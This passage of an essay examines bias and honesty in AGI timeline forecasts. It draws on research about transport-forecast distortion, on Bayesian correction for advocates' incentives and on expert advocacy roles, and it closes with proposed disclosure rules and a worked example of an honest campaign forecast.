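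Crawford and Sobel's model helps to explain why counting mature projects has an advantage over a percentage cut. The cut treats a serious developer and a speculator alike, and gives both a reason to ask for more. To count as mature, most projects that aren't yet connected must meet conditions such as posting financial security, controlling a site, ordering equipment and signing a building contract. Meeting these conditions is expensive for a developer who doesn't intend to build.

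The conditions work only if someone checks them, and ERCOT at first accepted the developer's own attestation for several, including the equipment orders and the building contract. After Texas's governor ordered an audit in August, ERCOT planned to inspect some sites and request further evidence, such as purchase orders and signed contracts. It scheduled its report for December 10, 2026, and recommended holding back the adjusted forecast until it had made its final decision on which projects count. In July, Vegas had told state senators to expect roughly 175,000 MW in 2032, less than half the preliminary figure.

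### Mistakes in discounting

A reader can easily discount the same forecast twice. If Arup had added 57 percent to the tram promoter's full £320 million, which already included an allowance for optimism, it would have got about £500 million instead of £400 million. A reader can make the same mistake with her own probabilities. Suppose she would give the event a 40 percent chance, but lowers this to 30 because AI companies exaggerate. If an advocate from one of those companies then says "before 2030" and she applies the advocate's discount as well, she ends up at 39 percent, instead of the 50 she would have reached by starting from 40 and discounting once. She should also check whether the author of a published figure has already corrected it before she corrects it herself.

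People also tend to discount only their opponents. Suppose the advocate says "before 2030", and a lobbyist against regulation says "not before 2030". The lobbyist is as biased as the advocate, but in the opposite direction, and would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. A reader who discounts both should stay at 30 percent, because the two statements cancel out. If she treats the lobbyist as disinterested and discounts only the advocate, she falls to 19 percent. If she discounts only the lobbyist, she rises to 50 percent. To guard against this, she can write down, before reading the statements, how often each speaker would say "soon" if it were false.

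It is a mistake to apply a correction from a field with settled outcomes to an AGI forecast. Suppose a laboratory announces at the end of 2026 that it will have AGI in three years. The Treasury's highest uplift for the duration of non-standard civil engineering works, 25 percent, would move the date from the end of 2029 to autumn 2030. Kahneman's curriculum team took about four times as long as it had estimated, and the same ratio would move the date to the end of 2038. The two dates are eight years apart solely because of the choice of comparison, and there is no record of past AGI projects from which to judge which comparison is better.

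Even the direction of the correction is uncertain. Cost overruns are a reason to expect AI milestones to arrive later than forecast, but the disinterested panels that forecast AI test scores predicted slower progress than occurred. Moving their dates later, as planners raise railway budgets to allow for overruns, would have made the errors larger.

For AGI, a reader can still use the Bayesian method with a range in place of a single discount. If she thinks the advocate would say "before 2030" between 50 and 80 percent of the time even if that were false, her belief that AGI will arrive before 2030 should be between 33 and 44 percent. If her decision would be the same at both ends of that range, she doesn't need a more exact discount.

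## What forecasters owe the people who use their forecasts

Readers can correct for a forecast's purpose only roughly, so they depend on forecasters to be open about it. The planning researcher Martin Wachs explained why this is difficult in "Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy" (1990). He wrote that a forecast is supposed to help people choose between options, both by law and in the public's view, but that the forecaster's boss or client often wants it to justify a choice politicians have already made. The forecaster then has to produce advocacy that passes for unbiased analysis.

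### How forecasts come to serve clients

Wachs interviewed consultants who admitted adjusting results to suit their clients. In *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game* (1991), Lave repeats one consultant's defence that he was at least less dishonest than some of his rivals. Wachs also knew of at least five people whose employers had fired and blacklisted them for objecting to changes in a forecast or telling newspapers about a distorted one.

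Lave, an economist, described how forecasters can bias a forecast without an obvious lie. A model of rail ridership needs many inputs, such as future incomes and passengers' willingness to change trains, and each has a range of defensible values. Picking the favourable end of several ranges produces what one practitioner called "compound optimism". If three independent inputs each have a 10 percent chance of turning out at least as favourable as assumed, the chance that all three do is 1 in 1,000. Forecasters can bias AGI models in the same way, because these models combine guesses about chip spending, better algorithms and how much AI speeds up research.

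The public can't easily check such a model, since only specialists can interpret it. Wachs (2009), in *Political Aspects of Forecasting*, adds that nobody can test a forecast for a project that never gets built. If the project does get built, people can test the forecast only after the decision to build has been made. So many people contribute to a forecast that no one feels responsible for it. In Miami, consultants forecast 202,000 daily subway riders, but 36,700 came. Taxpayers were supposed to subsidise each ride by $0.91 but paid $15.23. Los Angeles later hired the same firm because of its "track record of success".

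Forecasters sometimes see a problem that voters can't. PublicCEO's *OMG WTF emails show SANDAG knew forecasts were wrong* (2017) describes emails between staff at San Diego's regional planning agency. The agency took its forecast to voters even though staff had noticed that it assumed taxable sales would grow by 1.3 percent a year, compared with a historical average of 0.69 percent. Over 40 years, the first rate would raise sales by 68 percent and the second by 32 percent.

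Brinkman (2003) interviewed 29 forecasters for *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters*, a dissertation that Wachs supervised. Those most likely to introduce bias believed that their work had little effect on policy. Some were disillusioned about this and others were comfortable with it, but both groups made excuses that kept them from thinking about the consequences. Corruption may therefore not be the main cause of biased forecasts, but the sample wasn't random and people rarely confess corruption to an interviewer, so the study doesn't refute Wachs. It does suggest that forecasters should assume someone will act on what they publish.

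Brinkman argues that experts have duties to everyone who depends on their advice, not only to the client. At a minimum, they shouldn't present advocacy as neutral analysis, and they should publish the assumptions others need to check their analysis.

Professional codes haven't been enough to make forecasters meet these obligations. In *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge*, Flyvbjerg (2013) recounts how the American Planning Association, which has a code of ethics, prepared and then dropped a press campaign for his 2002 study of cost overruns. His contact explained that the media might put planners "among the guilty". The contact later said that the study hadn't needed the association's help, which Flyvbjerg disputes. Flyvbjerg isn't a neutral witness, but he quotes the messages. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) concludes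 that appeals to ethics won't change planners who gain from biased forecasts, so outsiders have to hold them to account.

Outside checks look more promising. By 2009 the US Federal Transit Administration was publishing its critiques of applicants' forecasts and checking the accuracy of earlier forecasts by the same agencies and consultants. Voulgaris (2017) found that transit forecasts had become less biased over time, while people in the field had come to see the purpose of forecasts less as promoting projects and more as informing local decisions. We would expect this if purpose affects accuracy. But projects had also become more modest, which explains some of the improvement in cost estimates.

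### Exaggerating in a good cause

Forecasters may also want to exaggerate when no client has asked them to. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a conflict between telling the whole truth, including the doubts, and winning public support for action against a danger. He said that winning support required media coverage, which meant offering frightening scenarios and saying little about doubts. Each scientist had to balance being effective and being honest, he said, and he added, "I hope that means being both." Critics often quoted him without that last sentence, as though he had recommended exaggeration.

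The argument that tempts forecasters, which Schneider described but did not endorse, runs roughly as follows:

1. The cause is right, so the action the forecaster wants would do a lot of good.
2. A fully hedged forecast won't persuade enough people to act.
3. An emphatic forecast, with an early date and few doubts, will.
4. The good this does outweighs the harm, including any loss of trust if the date passes and nothing happens.
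5. So the forecaster should publish the emphatic version.

A campaigner who warns about AI can use this argument, and so can a founder who believes AI will cure diseases and needs money to build it.

Premise 1 often depends on the forecast itself. An emergency halt to AI development may be right if AGI is three years away but wrong if it is thirty. A start-up that would save lives if AGI came in 2030 may only waste its investors' savings if AGI comes in 2050. Someone who shifts the forecast to an earlier date because the cause is right has assumed part of what the forecast was supposed to show. Lave imagines an idealistic planner who finds a ridership forecast too low. The planner decides he must have assumed too much income growth, lowers the projected incomes by 20 percent and finds the new result much more reasonable.

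Premises 2 and 3 are claims about audiences, and forecasters usually guess whether they are true, as Lifland did when he worried that stronger caveats would make *AI 2027* less credible. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments in which people read figures, such as the unemployment rate, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, and less than a vague verbal warning did. The figures were estimates of present facts, so the results could differ for AGI dates, but printing a range may reduce credibility less than forecasters fear. Emphasis also stops working once readers learn to discount it, and those readers will then misread honest forecasters.

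Premise 4 depends on how likely the date is to pass without AGI. On the lognormal forecast that the official and the lender shared, a campaigner who announces "AGI by the end of 2030" has a 78 percent chance of being wrong. Suppose the public thinks it equally likely that she is a reliable forecaster, whose confident predictions come true 80 percent of the time, or an exaggerator, whose predictions come true 20 percent of the time. After one miss, the chance that she is reliable should fall to

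$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8}=0.2.$$

If AGI then arrives in 2034, she will have lost most of her credibility just before people need to believe her. Other forecasters may lose credibility too. Brinkman notes that opponents can cite failed forecasts to block transport projects that deserve to go ahead.

People who make promises may suffer less when they miss. The firm that overestimated Miami's ridership more than fivefold kept winning work, perhaps because its client had wanted a subway and got one. A founder can keep the trust of early investors who sold their shares at a profit before the promised date. So trust sometimes survives a missed date, but mainly among people the error didn't hurt.

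Exaggerating a forecast gains little even in a real emergency, where the argument for it is strongest. If AGI is a year away, forecasters may have no later warning to save their credibility for, but an honest forecast would already be alarming.

Forecasters can still choose what to mention first. The campaigner can open with the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, as long as she also states that probability.

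### Is advocacy wrong, or only undeclared advocacy?

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke restates his account of the roles experts can play in policy. A *pure scientist* would publish the probabilities from an AGI forecast and stay out of the debate. A *science arbiter* would answer a ministry's factual questions, such as how likely AGI is by 2030. An *issue advocate* would use the forecast to argue for one policy, such as a licensing law. An *honest broker* would set out several policies and explain how each would fare if AGI came in 2029 or in 2045. Pielke accepts all four roles but objects to the *stealth issue advocate*, who disguises advocacy as science.

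Forecasters who hide their advocacy mislead readers. In the earlier example of the advocate of urgent regulation, a reader who mistook her for a disinterested forecaster would assign a probability of 60 percent instead of 39. Adler writes in a review of Pielke's book that, in the longer term, stealth advocates also weaken public confidence in scientific objectivity.

But declaring an interest isn't always enough. In an experiment Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't have to, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

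Nelson and Vucetich (2009) argue that environmental scientists can hardly avoid advocacy and should make it both justified and transparent. For forecasters, this means that a declared advocate may choose which policy to support and which true facts to cite for it, but may not change the probability. Forecasters must also declare every interest, since readers of Aschenbrenner's essay could easily recognise that he was campaigning without realising that he was also an investor.

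Honest brokers are hard to find. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* says they are more often organisations than individuals. Even organisations attract suspicion. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, Pielke himself has accused the UN's climate panel of stealth advocacy. An AI forecaster who can't credibly claim to be a broker would do better to admit being an advocate.

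### Harm from honest forecasts

A forecaster can be sincere, declare every interest and still hurt people. In *Responsible forecasting* (2024), revised as *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2025), Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues grouped the harms that forecasts cause into four classes. They interviewed 21 forecasting experts from universities and other organisations for 40 to 65 minutes each. One researcher sorted the answers by hand, and a language model, Claude 2.1, sorted them separately. The team checked the quotations the model picked out.

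| Class of harm | Example based on the interviews |
|---|---|
| Risk of injury | A forecast says people are safe, and then an earthquake strikes |
| Denial of important services | Aid misses the poorest people because a model failed to identify them |
| Infringement of human rights | A government reads a forecast of protests and suppresses them in advance |
| Erosion of social and democratic structures | Voters stay at home because polls show one party winning |

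They also sorted harms by whether the forecast was accurate and whether anyone intended the harm. An inaccurate forecast can do unintended harm. One interviewee described billions of dollars of unused servers, bought because a company had overestimated demand. An accurate forecast can also do unintended harm, for instance when people who expect a recession cut their spending and bring it on sooner. Similarly, a correct prediction that AI will replace translators in ten years might empty translation courses next year, while clients still need translators.

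People can cause harm intentionally with a false forecast, as when someone talks up a share price before selling, or with a true one, as when an army uses an aid agency's forecast to find and attack refugees. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues think intended harm is rare, but they interviewed forecasters about their own profession, and their study can't show how common any harm is. Wachs's interviews are less reassuring. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues also took their four classes from a Microsoft framework they had chosen in advance, so we can't treat the good fit as a discovery.

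The team proposes ten safeguards. Forecasters should fit the forecast to the decision, state the uncertainty, prefer simple models, follow good practice in testing them and audit them for bias. They should also ask users for feedback, consider possible misuse before publishing, control who has access and concentrate on forecasts where errors would do the most damage. The tenth safeguard, and the most useful for AI, is a *forecasting model card*, a standard label that lists the data, assumptions, conditions and uncertainty behind a forecast, along with a person or organisation accountable for it. Naming someone helps with the problem Wachs describes, where a forecast has so many contributors that nobody feels responsible for it.

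Controlling access may protect refugees, but it suits AGI forecasts less well because, as Taylor objected, outsiders can't check secret reasons.

### Rules that readers can check

Penalties would be hard to apply to AGI forecasts. Lave wanted consultants to repay their fees if their forecasts missed by more than a set percentage, but this would punish bad luck as well as bias, and holding a fee in escrow until 2052 would be impractical. Investors who lose money sometimes sue. Bain (2015), in *Ethics and advocacy in forecasting revisited*, reported large lawsuits over toll-road forecasts in Australia and the United States. He was working for the plaintiffs in several of them. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest asking whether the forecaster took reasonable care, as in medical malpractice. Six rules would let readers judge that without waiting for the outcome.

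1. **State the purpose and the funder.** Do this in the first version, unlike Epoch AI with FrontierMath, and include anything the author stands to gain.
2. **Print the distribution beside the headline date.** Three dates, for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, are usually enough, with a note on whether they allow for "never". Manski, an economist, finds that policy analysts commonly give single predictions and rarely express uncertainty.
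3. **Name the statistic.** Say whether the headline date is a median, a mode or an early quantile, and define the event.
4. **Keep the wording constant.** Write one sentence and copy it into every document, so that "could" doesn't become "will" on a web page.
5. **Say what would change the forecast.** Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI late should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.
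6. **Record revisions.** Lave describes a light-rail line in Portland for which planners had projected 42,400 daily riders in 1990. Shortly before it opened, they predicted 17,000 for the first year. When about 20,000 came, the local media reported a success.

Each use needs something extra.

| Use | What the author should add |
|---|---|
| Policy | Whether the request would change if the median were ten years later, and the losses behind any readiness date |
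| Fundraising | A late date as prominent as the early one, and no firmer wording in a pitch than in the prospectus |
| Internal planning | Separate entries for the target and the forecast, with dated copies that staff can score later |
| Research | Results for every wording of the question, with the main conditions in the abstract, because that is the part people quote |

A dishonest forecaster can invent probabilities and still follow all of these rules. But she then has to use the same false numbers in every document, and she leaves a record that others can score.

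### A forecast rewritten

Suppose a campaign group publishes this: "AGI could arrive as early as 2029. Congress must fund an AI testing agency now." The group believes the lognormal forecast, so the first sentence is true. With some invented details about the group, a version that follows the rules could read:

> We campaign for AI testing, and our donors paid for this forecast. By AGI we mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. As of December 2026, we see a 10 percent chance of AGI by mid-2029, 50 percent by the end of 2034 (our median) and 90 percent by spring 2052. These dates account for laws that might slow AI down, but not for the possibility that AGI never arrives. A testing agency would take five years to build, and we see a 30 percent chance that AGI will arrive sooner, so we ask Congress to fund the agency now. We would still ask for this if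 our median were 2044. If AI can complete month-long software projects without help by the end of 2027, we will move our median to before 2032. A year ago our median was the end of 2036. We moved it earlier because AI took over more research work than we expected.

This version is much longer than the original, but it contains a better argument. Legislators can learn from "as early as 2029" only that something is possible. The 30 percent chance that an agency started today will be too late is a reason for them to start one. For a speech, the group could shorten the statement to "Even if Congress acts today, we see a 30 percent chance that AGI will arrive before the testing agency is ready," which is both effective and honest, as Schneider hoped.

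A founder using the same forecast to raise money would give the same three dates, but he should start with the 50% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2034.

The group will also have to revise its median as time passes without AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029 and there is no other news, the same distribution gives a new median of spring 2036. The group should record this as the effect of time passing, separately from any change in its views about the technology.
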